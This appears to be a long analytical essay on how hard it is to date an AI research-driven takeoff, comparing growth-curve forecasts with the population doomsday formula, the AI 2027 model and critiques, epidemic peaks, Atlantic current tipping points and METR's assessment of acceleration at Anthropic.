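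The actual figure appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey for the release of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, or roughly 60% of the gain required for the loop to sustain itself.

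Cunningham and his co-authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Research output also rises by less than engineers' productivity, because it depends on experiments as well as labour. On this evidence, feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

But 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising.

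The result is also sensitive to r. With Epoch AI's estimate of 1.89 for language models, the requirement falls to about 8% per point, and even the average would meet it. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Epoch AI measured research effort by counting people, while Cunningham and colleagues also count computing power. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting that as research input would instead make r smaller, because effort would have grown faster.

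In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose". They would not rule out a long and rapid acceleration because they found the evidence for each of the main bottlenecks less than overwhelming. The paper lists some evidence that AI is becoming a better researcher. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on decisions about what to do next in a project. Claude models from 2025 did better than the researchers half of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time.

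An acceleration could also stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the capabilities that improve algorithms from the broader ones that the economy needs. A computer can quickly check whether a new program trains a model faster, but it takes much longer to find out whether advice on running a hospital was good. The feedback loop requires only the ability to improve algorithms, so algorithms could improve ever faster while most other work changed slowly. This would fit Epoch AI's finding that the speed-up since 2024 is clearest in programming and mathematics.

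Revenue adds a slower feedback loop, because better AI earns more money to pay for more chips, so hardware is no longer fixed. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, automating all software research and only 5% of research in other sectors leads output to a blow-up date within six years. Feedback through revenue and chip production could therefore push progress over the threshold even if software alone could not.

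### How far away the threshold is

Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to become 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, a much larger gap than Cunningham and colleagues find. Their return of 9%, against a requirement of 15%, leaves a shortfall of less than twofold. Much of this difference could come from how much one trusts engineers' reports of their own productivity. Under the economists' calibration, Naam's range would mean that AI had made researchers only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive since early 2025, rather than four times. METR's survey of technical workers, also based on self-reports, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

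Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate the missing link without relying on self-reported productivity. They multiply the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by a factor for the value of a more capable model relative to more copies of the old one. Older data put that factor between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach the required 15% per point, a company would have to spend half of its research budget on running AI researchers if the factor is 0.3, and all of it if the factor is 0.15. If the share were a tenth, the loop would be 5 to 10 times too weak, the same shortfall as Naam's.

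Chan and colleagues agree that the gains from automation have not reached the threshold but think that newer systems are probably approaching it. The paper calls preparation urgent, and its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of its competitor Anthropic. The paper is not independent evidence about the strength of the loop, because it relies on Epoch AI's estimates for r and cites Cunningham and colleagues for the present state of the feedback.

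Both groups want AI companies to disclose how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues ask for public figures, while Chan and colleagues propose reports to governments and outside auditors. Cunningham and colleagues say there is no public data yet on spending on AI labour. The 100-fold increase at OpenAI shows only that AI labour's share of research compute started at 1% or less, since a larger share could not have grown 100-fold.

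## How small errors in growth rates move the date

A forecaster who expects research feedback to make little difference can assume that a measure of AI progress keeps doubling at a constant pace. The waiting time is then the number of doublings still needed, multiplied by the doubling time:

T = D · log₂(H*/H₀)

D is the doubling time, H₀ is the present level and H* is the required level. METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. A horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, is 167 times as long, so it takes about 7.4 doublings. METR's fits since 2024, 2023 and 2019 give three different doubling times:

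| Doubling time | Waiting time | Date of a 2,000-hour horizon | Extra wait if the required level is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.8 years | Late 2027 | 10 months |
| 131 days | 2.6 years | Autumn 2028 | 14 months |
| 197 days | 4.0 years | Early 2030 | 21 months |

These dates show how sensitive the calculation is to the doubling time. They are not forecasts, because nobody knows whether any of the three doubling times will last or what a model with a 2,000-hour horizon could do.

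The waiting time is proportional to the doubling time, so a 10% error in the doubling time produces a 10% error in the waiting time. A tenfold error in the required level or the starting point shifts the date by 3.3 doublings, however far away the target is. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings. With a doubling time of 131 days, the 2,000-hour horizon would arrive in November 2027 if the true figure was 66 hours and in March 2029 if it was 5.3 hours.

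For small errors, the two effects add up:

error in T ≈ n × (error in D) + D × (error in n)

where n is the number of doublings needed. If the target is one doubling away, a ten-day error in the doubling time moves the date by only ten days, and most of the uncertainty comes from measuring the present horizon. At 7.4 doublings, the same error moves the date by 74 days. Better measurement of today's models therefore helps most with near milestones, while distant ones depend increasingly on the growth rate.

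Forecasts of the horizon on a given date are far more sensitive to the doubling time than forecasts of when a given horizon will be reached. In February 2028, two years after the starting point, the three doubling times give horizons of about 160, 570 and 3,500 hours. The highest is 22 times the lowest, although the doubling times differ only by a factor of 2.2. The same doubling times give dates for reaching a 2,000-hour horizon that are within about two years of each other.

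### When the doubling time shrinks

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, the growth rate of software efficiency S is proportional to S^(λ−β), as in the previous section. Let ε stand for λ − β, let g be the growth rate now, and measure S as a multiple of its present value. Then

dS/dt = g · S^(1+ε)

Dividing by S^(1+ε) and integrating from the present, when S is 1, gives the time needed to reach any later value of S:

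t = (1 − S^(−ε)) / (gε)

If ε is positive, S^(−ε) shrinks towards zero as S grows, so the blow-up date is at

t = 1 / (gε)

Because the returns to research r equal λ/β, ε is β(r − 1). With β at 1, ε is simply the amount by which r exceeds 1. The table takes g as 1 a year, which would multiply efficiency by about 2.7 in a year if the rate stayed constant:

| r | Time to the blow-up date | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
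|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | No such date | 10 years |
| 1 | No such date | 6.9 years |
| 1.1 | 10 years | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5 years | 3.7 years |
| 1.5 | 2 years | 1.9 years |

An error in g still has a proportional effect on the date, as in the exponential case. An error in r can move the date much more, because the date depends on the difference between r and 1, which can be small. If r is 1.1, give or take 0.05, the blow-up date is between 6.7 and 20 years away. With the same margin around 1.5, the range of dates is only about five months wide.

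The published estimates of r are far too imprecise to predict a blow-up date. Tadepalli's central value of 1.07 would put the date about 14 years away under the table's assumptions. The top of his range, 2.52, would put it eight months away, and the bottom, 0.45, gives no date. Averaging over the possible values of r doesn't help either. If r could be any value close to 1, values just above 1 put the date so far away that the average is infinite. A forecaster can report a median, but should also report the probability that there is no blow-up date.

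The times in the last column of the table are much less sensitive to r. The time to a thousandfold gain falls from ten years at an r of 0.9 to five years at an r of 1.1. That is a large difference for planning, but the time falls without a jump as r passes 1. The threshold therefore matters less for the date of a specific milestone than the blow-up formula implies, provided the milestone is close enough for growth to reach it on either side of the threshold.

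### The population forecast for November 2026

The best-known blow-up date in the scientific literature, 13 November 2026, passed recently. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), an article in *Science*, predicted that the world's population would become infinite on that day if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years.

They started from the observation that crowding usually slows a population's growth, because animals compete for food and space. That produces a logistic curve. But people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming its environment and grow faster. The three researchers therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people and fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958:

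N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. In the notation above, ε is about 1, so the growth rate doubles whenever the population does. Each doubling takes half the remaining time.

The population estimates typically deviated from the curve by only about 7%, and the stated error in the date was ±5.5 years. Von Foerster and colleagues also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the population figures of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 from those of hers, and Napoleon to within 30 from those of his. They thought they were much better placed, because they had to extend a record of almost two thousand years by only 4%. Although that extrapolation is short in years, the population on the curve doubles infinitely many times during it.

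At the beginning of 2026, the formula gave a population of about 205 billion. The actual figure for the year is 8.3 billion.

The break appears in the growth rate decades before it appears in the population. Growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, when the formula required only 1.7%. From 1980 onwards, the formula required more than 2.1%, and the real rate was falling. But the population had built up a lead during its years of unusually fast growth, and that lead took time to disappear. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds that the population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), growth began to fall behind the predicted path around 1993. The forecast therefore looked good for about 25 years after the growth rate stopped rising. In the 1970s and 1980s it was more accurate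 than many demographers' projections.

The trend broke because people began to have fewer children. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes the loop behind the old trend, in which more people produced more technology and more technology supported more people. The loop broke when population growth slowed in the 1960s, because advances in technology no longer increased the population at the old rate.

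Von Foerster and his co-authors proposed breaking the loop by roughly halving the birth rate. According to IBTimes UK, the birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. The population is still growing by a little under 1% a year.

The stated error of 5.5 years was too small because it measured only how precisely the data fixed the date if the formula was right. The formula stopped being right eight years after publication. More population estimates from before 1960 would have reduced the stated error without improving the forecast. An AI forecast that gives a confidence interval for a fitted curve has the same limitation unless it also allows for a change in the curve.

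### What randomness does to the curve

A smooth formula gives a single date but leaves out the many shocks in history. In a superexponential process, a setback has lasting effects because it lowers both the current level and the rate of growth from that level. Under Von Foerster's formula, the length of the delay depends heavily on when the shock occurs. Losing a tenth of the population in the year 1000 would have delayed the blow-up date by about 115 years, while losing the same proportion in 1960 would have delayed it by less than eight.

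*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) describes an attempt, made for Open Philanthropy, to build such shocks into the model. Roodman studied gross world product, the total output of the world economy, instead of population. The technical paper (Roodman, 2026) fits a stochastic diffusion to output since 10,000 BCE. In this type of equation, growth depends on the current level of output and on a continuous series of random disturbances. Running the equation many times gives a spread of possible paths, each with its own date.

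The model makes an economic explosion "all but inevitable", with output reaching infinity in a median year of 2047. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by a colleague of Roodman's, reports a 50% chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043. The median date for growth that fast is thus only four years before the median date for infinite output.

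Roodman finds that most historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions, so the curve runs through the middle of the data. But a perfectly calibrated model would put only a fifth of the observations in that band. The historical series is therefore smoother than the model's random disturbances imply.

The randomness spreads out the dates but doesn't correct a wrong curve. Nearly every path still explodes, because the model applies one relationship between output and growth to twelve thousand years of history. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, calls the near-certainty of an explosion implausible. He suggests a model with several variables might better reproduce the stable growth of recent decades. If natural resources are one of those variables, output no longer reaches infinity, and an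 explosion can turn into a collapse. He takes the model's good fit to history as a sign that the world economy is unstable over long periods, and he thinks a wide range of futures is possible.

There is also a good explanation for why growth has not accelerated since about 1880. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out that if new ideas get harder to find, even steady exponential growth needs an exponentially growing population. Growth can speed up if higher output leads to more people, but that link weakened in the 1960s. Alexander suggests that AI could restore this feedback loop by turning money into researchers. If so, the old data are evidence that such a loop can produce superexponential growth, but they can't be used to date its return, which depends on how well AI replaces researchers rather than on birth rates.

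### The curve in *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario came out in April 2025 with a model of when an AI company would develop a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extended METR's 80% time horizon, starting from 15 minutes. It gave 45% weight to a superexponential curve in which the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

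In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique, most of it about this curve. The doubling times form a geometric series, whose sum is

t₁ / (1 − d)

where t₁ is the first doubling time and d is the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one. With t₁ at 4.5 months and d at 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. This is the earlier formula 1/(gε) in different notation, with an ε of about 0.15. The model also allowed for AI speeding up research, which brings the date forward.

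titotal objected that neither the present horizon nor the required one appears in the formula. If today's AI had a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the curve would still reach infinity after 45 months. It would spend the first 44 of them getting to 15 minutes and then cover everything from 15 minutes to infinity in the last one.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), Eli Lifland and his co-authors argue that this thought experiment shortens the AI's starting horizon but wrongly leaves the initial doubling time unchanged. They tie the doubling time to the AI's capability, so an AI with a much shorter horizon should also start with a much longer doubling time. They assume that the doubling time should still be 4.5 months when the horizon reaches 15 minutes. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling would then take about 16 years, and the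 blow-up date would be about 163 years away.

That answers the objection about nanoseconds, but the date still depends heavily on d, the ratio of each doubling time to the one before. The original model set d to exactly 0.9 in every superexponential simulation, so each doubling took 10% less time than the last and the blow-up date was 45 months away. With the same first doubling time, the date would be 90 months away if each doubling took 5% less time than the last, and 30 months away if each took 15% less. Lifland soon added uncertainty about d, and the team's next model used a median of 0.92, which would move the date to 56 months away.

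METR's data were not enough to determine the shape of the curve. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to the 11 models that METR had measured, and both fit about equally well. One was the superexponential curve from *AI 2027* with slightly different parameter values, and its horizon reached infinity by 2030. The other also grew faster than an exponential but never reached infinity, and it gave a horizon of a few months in 2030.

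Lifland and his co-authors agree that the recent speed-up in the data is not strong evidence for their curve, and rely instead on two conceptual arguments. First, because horizons are measured in human working time, an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Second, very long tasks mostly require general skills such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. An AI that can work for a thousand years probably needs few new skills to work for two thousand, whereas going from one minute to two may require a lot of specialised knowledge.

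For these reasons, they wrote that they should have given the superexponential curve more weight than 45%. The arguments are reasonable, but they don't establish a date. The *Response* concedes that the horizon could grow almost exponentially for years and shoot up only near the end, though it calls this less likely. Lifland also estimated how hard successive doublings would be, without first checking what his answers implied for the curve. His estimates suggested that the curve sped up too much at short horizons compared with long ones. He guesses that the speedup becomes substantial somewhere between horizons of weeks and months, which would make measurements at shorter horizons a poor guide to it.

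The critique also described an error in how the model calculated AI's effect on the speed of research. In the model, AI already made progress 1.1 times as fast, and a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. The halfway value was the geometric mean of these two figures, 3.06. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the gain above 1, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a halfway value of 1.87 after adding back the 1. Both methods start and end at the same values, but correcting this error alone delayed the median date by nine months.

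This and other corrections, several of them prompted by a second critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median in Lifland's version of the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The *Response* considers a shift of this size normal in such a young field and argues that a flawed model combined with intuition is still better than intuition alone. But a median that moves by 27 months when critics check the code is much too unstable to support a specific date. The remaining 30% chance is still a good reason to prepare for an early arrival.

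titotal also drew six curves that someone could defend as consistent with METR's data. On some of them the superhuman coder arrives within a year, on others it takes up to ten years, and on one it never arrives. Lifland and his co-authors liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have fitted well on their own blog.

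## Why a turning point is hard to date in advance

If AI progress never reaches the superhuman coder, its curve has to level off somewhere. The usual formula for growth that levels off is the logistic curve:

x = K / (1 + e^(−g(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, g is the early growth rate and t₀ is the turning point (strictly, the inflection point), when x reaches half the ceiling. Forecasters mostly want to know K and t₀, but early data contain very little information about either.

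Long before the turning point, e^(−g(t − t₀)) is much larger than 1, so the 1 in the formula hardly matters and the curve is close to

x ≈ K·e^(−g·t₀) · e^(gt)

This is a plain exponential. On a logarithmic chart, its slope gives g and its height gives the product K·e^(−g·t₀), but we can't determine K and t₀ separately from the chart. If the ceiling is twice as high and the turning point comes one doubling time later, the early curve is the same. For the same early curve, a ceiling a thousand times as high puts the turning point about ten doubling times later.

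The logistic curve falls short of the exponential by exactly the share of the ceiling it has reached. The last column counts time in doublings at the early rate:

| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall below the exponential | Doubling times left before the turning point |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 6.6 |
| 5% | 5% | 4.2 |
| 10% | 10% | 3.2 |
| 20% | 20% | 2 |
| 33% | 33% | 1 |

Suppose METR's 50% time horizon follows a logistic curve with an early doubling time of 131 days, and the true figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. With a ceiling of 120 hours, the turning point would come in spring 2027, and Opus 4.6's horizon would already be 10% below the early exponential trend. Raising the ceiling to 12,000 hours would move the turning point to autumn 2029 and reduce that shortfall to 0.1%. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is far too wide to distinguish a 10% shortfall from a 0.1%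 one.

If measurements were perfect, three of them would be enough. Prasse, Achterberg and Van Mieghem (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Predicting Epidemic Outbreaks*, give formulas for the one logistic curve that passes through three equally spaced points. They then calculate what happens if the last point is slightly off. In their example, the ceiling is 1, the growth rate is 0.5 and the turning point comes at time 10. The table applies their formulas to measurements at times 0, 2.5 and 5:

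| Error in the last measurement | Estimated ceiling | Estimated turning point | Estimated growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% too low | 0.48 | 8.4 | 0.507 |
| 2% too low | 0.66 | 9.1 | 0.504 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 0.500 |
| 2% too high | 2.04 | 11.5 | 0.497 |
| 4% too high | No logistic curve fits | – | – |

A 4% error in one direction halves the estimated ceiling, and the same error in the other direction removes it, while the estimated growth rate barely changes. Errors in the first two measurements would make the estimates even worse.

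### The hidden damping term

Many measurements with independent errors would eventually average out the noise. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, argue that even perfect data might not be enough, because the process may not be logistic at all. A sigmoid is any S-shaped curve, and the logistic is only the most common one. It solves the equation

dx/dt = g·x·(1 − x/K)

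The part in brackets is the damping term. It starts near 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling, and in the logistic case it falls in a straight line as x grows. In other processes, it can stay at 1 until x reaches half the ceiling, so the curve is exactly exponential up to that point. Even infinitely many perfect measurements taken while x is below 0.5 would then fit a ceiling of 1, 2 or 5 equally well.

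A turning point can be hard to date in advance when the people who come first differ from those who come later. The early buyers of a new technology are mostly enthusiasts, so their behaviour may be no guide to whether everyone else will buy it. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic in a population split into a 10% group and a 90% group. In one version, 80% of the large group was immune. In the other, nobody in the large group was immune, but its members took ten days to become infectious instead of one. The case counts were indistinguishable for 18 days and then diverged enormously.

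In another simulated epidemic, the researchers refitted a logistic curve as new cases came in. The predicted turning point kept moving, staying close to the date of the latest forecast until the real turning point arrived. They consider this one of two typical errors in sigmoid forecasts, along with wildly varying estimates of the ceiling.

Forecasts place the turning point too soon because a fitted curve has a ceiling only if growth seems to have slowed, and in noisy data only a large slowdown stands out. On a logistic curve, once the percentage growth rate has fallen by a third, the turning point is just one initial doubling time away. A random dip in the latest data can therefore look like the approach of a plateau.

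Forecasters have misdated "peak oil" for decades. In 1956 M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have since repeatedly predicted an imminent peak, though not all of them fitted sigmoids directly, and production kept rising. A peer-reviewed COVID-19 forecast from July 2020 put the worldwide peak in late October and the final total at 14.12 million infections. When Sandberg and colleagues wrote their paper, the count was already at least ten times that total.

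### The peak of an epidemic

Epidemiologists know much more about how a disease spreads than anyone knows about what drives AI progress. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, tested whether such knowledge is enough to date a peak. They took the standard model, in which susceptible people become infected and later recover or die, and added confinement. Susceptible people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p. Infected people pass on the virus at a rate β and stop being infectious at a rate m, because they recover or die. A lockdown ends the growth of the epidemic only if

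(β/m) · p/(p + q) < 1

Whether exponential growth resumes depends on the number of people each infected person infects at the outset, multiplied by the share of susceptible people who are out of confinement in the long run. If this product is above 1, exponential growth resumes at a lower rate until too few people are left to infect. The curve bends downwards at first in either case, so a visible slowdown doesn't show that the epidemic is under control.

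Castro and his co-authors fitted the model to Spain's official counts of active cases from 1 to 29 March 2020. Schools had closed on 11 March, and a strict lockdown had begun on 14 March. The model matched the past very well, but its 95% interval for the future ranged from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth. Only 26% of the parameter values consistent with the data led to a peak, and the dates of those peaks varied widely.

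The formula for the peak explains why. Counted from the start of confinement, the peak comes at

t = ln[βq / (m(p + q) − βp)] / (p + q)

As m(p + q) − βp approaches zero, the predicted date of the peak goes to infinity. The preprint *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) gives typical daily rates of 0.425 for β, 0.062 for q and 0.021 for m from its fit to Spanish data. With those values, the peak comes after 54 days if people leave confinement at a rate p of 0.1% a day, after 62 days at 0.2% and after 87 days at 0.3%. Above 0.32%, the lockdown never produces a peak. The date of an AI takeoff is similarly unstable when the returns to research are close to 1.

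Spain's epidemic peaked around 18 April. That doesn't refute the 26% estimate, because the government closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended, and no curve fitted to the earlier cases could have included that decision.

The researchers also tested the method on noise-free artificial data, generated by their own model in a case where the lockdown fails. Fitting only the growth phase still left a wide range of possible paths and a 3% chance that the lockdown would work. They conclude that better data are necessary but not sufficient. Still, the method correctly gave a 97% probability that the lockdown would fail, so good data helped much more in predicting whether the epidemic would peak than how large it would become.

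The end of the epidemic was still hard to date after the peak. With data up to 9 May, Castro and colleagues could predict when active cases would fall below 1,000 only to within about three months.

### Dating a collapse of Atlantic currents

Climate scientists have looked for warning signs in a system's fluctuations as well as in its trend. A system that is losing stability recovers more slowly from disturbances. Its fluctuations grow larger, which raises their variance, and last longer, which raises the correlation between one measurement and the next. The best-known attempt to find these signs concerns the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), the currents that carry warm water north.

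Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, used these signs to estimate when the circulation would collapse. Continuous measurements of the currents began only in 2004, so they used sea surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 as a stand-in. In their model, the remaining distance to the tipping point is inversely proportional to the square of the variance, so a quarter of the distance remains when the variance has doubled. They assumed that the distance had shrunk at a steady rate since 1924 and calculated when it would reach zero. Two versions of the method gave 2057 and 2065, the second with a 95% interval of 2037 to 2109.

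The estimated date of collapse depends heavily on how much the variance has grown. Under the paper's assumptions, a doubling between 1924 and 2020 would put the collapse in 2052. A 50% increase would put it in 2097, a 20% increase would put it in 2238, and no increase would give no date.

One study measured the currents by taking the temperature of the northern Atlantic and subtracting twice the global average, because this best matched independent estimates of the flow. Subtracting the global average only once moved the central estimate of the turning point from 2065 to 2123.

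In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a simulated system that cannot tip, and it produced a date every time. They then repeated the Atlantic calculation with other temperature records and other measures of the currents. The estimates ranged from the 2000s to beyond the year 4700, and some were infinite. Of the records they compared, only the one that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen had used showed variance rising throughout, and part of that rise came from how its compilers had filled gaps in the early data.

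The assumption of a steady rate is also weak. The logarithm of atmospheric carbon dioxide has risen roughly in a straight line since 1850, but Ben-Yami and colleagues say this trend would continue only under an extreme scenario with no climate policy and rapid growth in fossil fuel use.

Their criticism applies much more to the date than to the warning. After allowing for uncertainty in the temperature records, they still found significant signs that the circulation had become less stable, but the same uncertainty gave tipping dates from 2050 to infinity.

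An indicator based on the physics may be more reliable than the statistical signs. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) simulated a collapse of the circulation in a detailed climate model. They found that the amount of fresh water it carried across the Atlantic's southern boundary reached a minimum before the collapse. The statistical signs gave different results depending on which years the researchers analysed.

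The dispute continues. According to *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*, early-warning indicators suggest the circulation is losing stability, but recent work has found mechanisms that should stabilise it. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) adds that the collapses in climate simulations may be temporary responses rather than true switches between two stable states.

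A takeoff would be harder to detect this way. Fluctuations in the currents are informative because the currents return to a balance after each disturbance. AI capabilities have no such balance, so there is no obvious reason for their fluctuations to grow before a threshold.

### Curves that bend upwards

An upward bend is as hard to see in early data as a downward one. The table applies the previous section's equation, dS/dt = g·S^(1+ε), with g at 1 a year and a starting value of 1. The exponential column has an ε of 0 and the superexponential column an ε of 0.1:

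| Years | Exponential | Superexponential | Superexponential is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.87 | 6% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 9.31 | 26% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 35.4 | 76% |
| 5 | 148 | 1,024 | 590% |
| 10 | 22,026 | No value | – |

In practice the gap is even harder to detect, because a forecaster has to estimate g from the same data. An exponential that grows slightly faster, with a g of about 1.12, can stay within roughly 3% of the superexponential curve throughout the first two years. By year 5, the superexponential is four times as high.

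More data would help to distinguish them only if the errors are independent, as *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* says of the logistic case. Errors in AI measurements are often not independent. When METR changed its task suite, for example, the estimates for old and new models shifted in opposite directions, and adding more models to the old suite would not have revealed the problem.

In the comments under *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, a reader asks whether the argument also holds for superexponential trends. The reply suggests that the equivalent of the damping term might be a further growth term. Changing one sign in the logistic equation gives the simplest example:

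dx/dt = g·x·(1 + x/K)

Here K is the level at which the feedback has doubled the growth rate, rather than a ceiling. When x is 10% of K, this curve is 10% above the exponential and reaches infinity 3.5 doubling times later. The logistic curve at the same point is 10% below the exponential and begins to slow down 3.2 doubling times later. When x is 1% of K, the two curves are about 2% apart, with the blow-up 6.7 doubling times away and the slowdown 6.6. The same early data can therefore fit a slowdown or a blow-up at almost the same date.

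The new growth term could also stay at zero until x crosses a threshold, like a damping term that starts only halfway to the ceiling. Research feedback could behave somewhat like this if AI contributes little to research until it can do most of the work. Capability data from below the threshold would then not show that the threshold exists.

The shape of the curve therefore can't justify a confident forecast of either a plateau or a takeoff. A plateau depends on a damping term and a takeoff on a growth term, and both are too small to measure. Either forecast may turn out to be right, but it needs evidence from outside the curve.

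### Knowing the ceiling or the mechanism

Knowing the ceiling from evidence other than the curve itself helps most in dating a turning point. For example, a disease can't infect more people than there are, and if each infected person initially infects three others, a simple model puts herd immunity at two-thirds of the population. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* suggests extending the exponential to a known ceiling and then estimating how far the real curve will lag behind it. A curve that doesn't slow in its first half reaches half the ceiling at the same time as the exponential, while a logistic curve gets there one doubling time later. For a time horizon that doubles every 131 days, choosing between these shapes would move the turning point by only about four months.

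AI benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, so forecasters can estimate when they will level off. They can't do the same for AI capabilities in general, because nobody knows the ceiling. Physical limits on compute can partly substitute for a known ceiling, because forecasters can estimate them from chip production and power supplies instead of from the capability curve.

When the ceiling is unknown, Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating an estimate made before the turning point as a lower bound if the damping probably grows slowly at first, and as an upper bound if it probably sets in quickly. Either way, the forecaster needs some idea of the mechanism.

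They also tested how much knowing the growth rate helps. They took five noisy measurements from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, all before the turning point, and estimated the ceiling. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. But they had assumed at the start that any ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely. The average of that range is 1, the true ceiling, so a method that ignored the data would have done better. The test is therefore weak evidence that knowing the growth rate is enough to estimate the ceiling.

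A takeoff would depend on research feedback, in which AI speeds up the research that improves it. With better data from AI companies on their own research, forecasters could see this feedback growing before it is strong enough to change the trend in AI capabilities.

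## How an acceleration is detected after it starts

An acceleration in AI progress becomes easier to detect with each model released after it starts, though earlier data can't show when it will start. If the growth rate doubles, about half a year of releases can be enough to distinguish the change from random variation. Finding the cause takes longer, because most of the evidence about how much AI contributes to AI research is inside the AI companies. METR's report of 5 November 2026 on Anthropic is so far the most detailed outside attempt to detect an acceleration and find its cause.

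### One slope or two

The usual test fits the data twice, once with a single straight line and once with a line whose slope can change at a break date τ:

y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

Here y is the index score at time t, a is the starting level, b is the old growth rate and c is the change in the growth rate after the break. If c is 0, the formula gives the single line. The two-slope line always fits at least as well because it has an extra parameter, so a better fit doesn't by itself show that growth changed. The test is how large c is compared with its standard error, the typical size of the error that random scatter produces in it. By convention, c should be at least two standard errors from zero, which chance alone produces about one time in twenty. Epoch AI also tests the fit on data left out of it, which helps avoid adding an unnecessary bend.

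Suppose an index has grown 15 points a year for so long that a forecaster knows the rate exactly, and then the rate doubles to 30. A new model comes out every two months, and its score typically lands 2 points above or below the trend. The forecaster fits a separate line to the new models. The standard error of its slope is

s / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where s is the scatter, tᵢ are the release dates in years and t̄ is their average. The last two columns give the average size of the change, measured in standard errors:

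| New releases | Months from first to last | Standard error, points a year | If the rate doubles | If the rate rises by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 17.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 6 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 8 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 10 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 2.6 |

The forecaster has only about a 40% chance of seeing a change of more than two standard errors after four months, and almost an 80% chance after six. In practice detection takes longer, because the old rate and the break date are also uncertain. Trying many break dates and keeping the most striking one produces too many false breaks, as does repeating the test after every release.

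The forecaster can detect an acceleration sooner by assuming, as the formula for y does, that the new line starts where the old one ended. Three releases are then as informative as four were without the assumption. But if the assumption is wrong, a one-off jump looks like faster growth. Suppose a new family of models scores 4 points above the old trend and then improves at the old rate. The formula, fitted to three releases, would show growth speeding up by about 14 points a year, almost the full doubling. A one-off jump is no evidence about next year's growth, so forecasters have to rule it out before they extrapolate the faster rate.

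### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to their summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic gave them internal data on pre-training, reinforcement learning and training compute; benchmark scores for unreleased models; its own analyses of the acceleration; and its forecasts for future models. They also interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. METR accepts no payment for such work, although the companies give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

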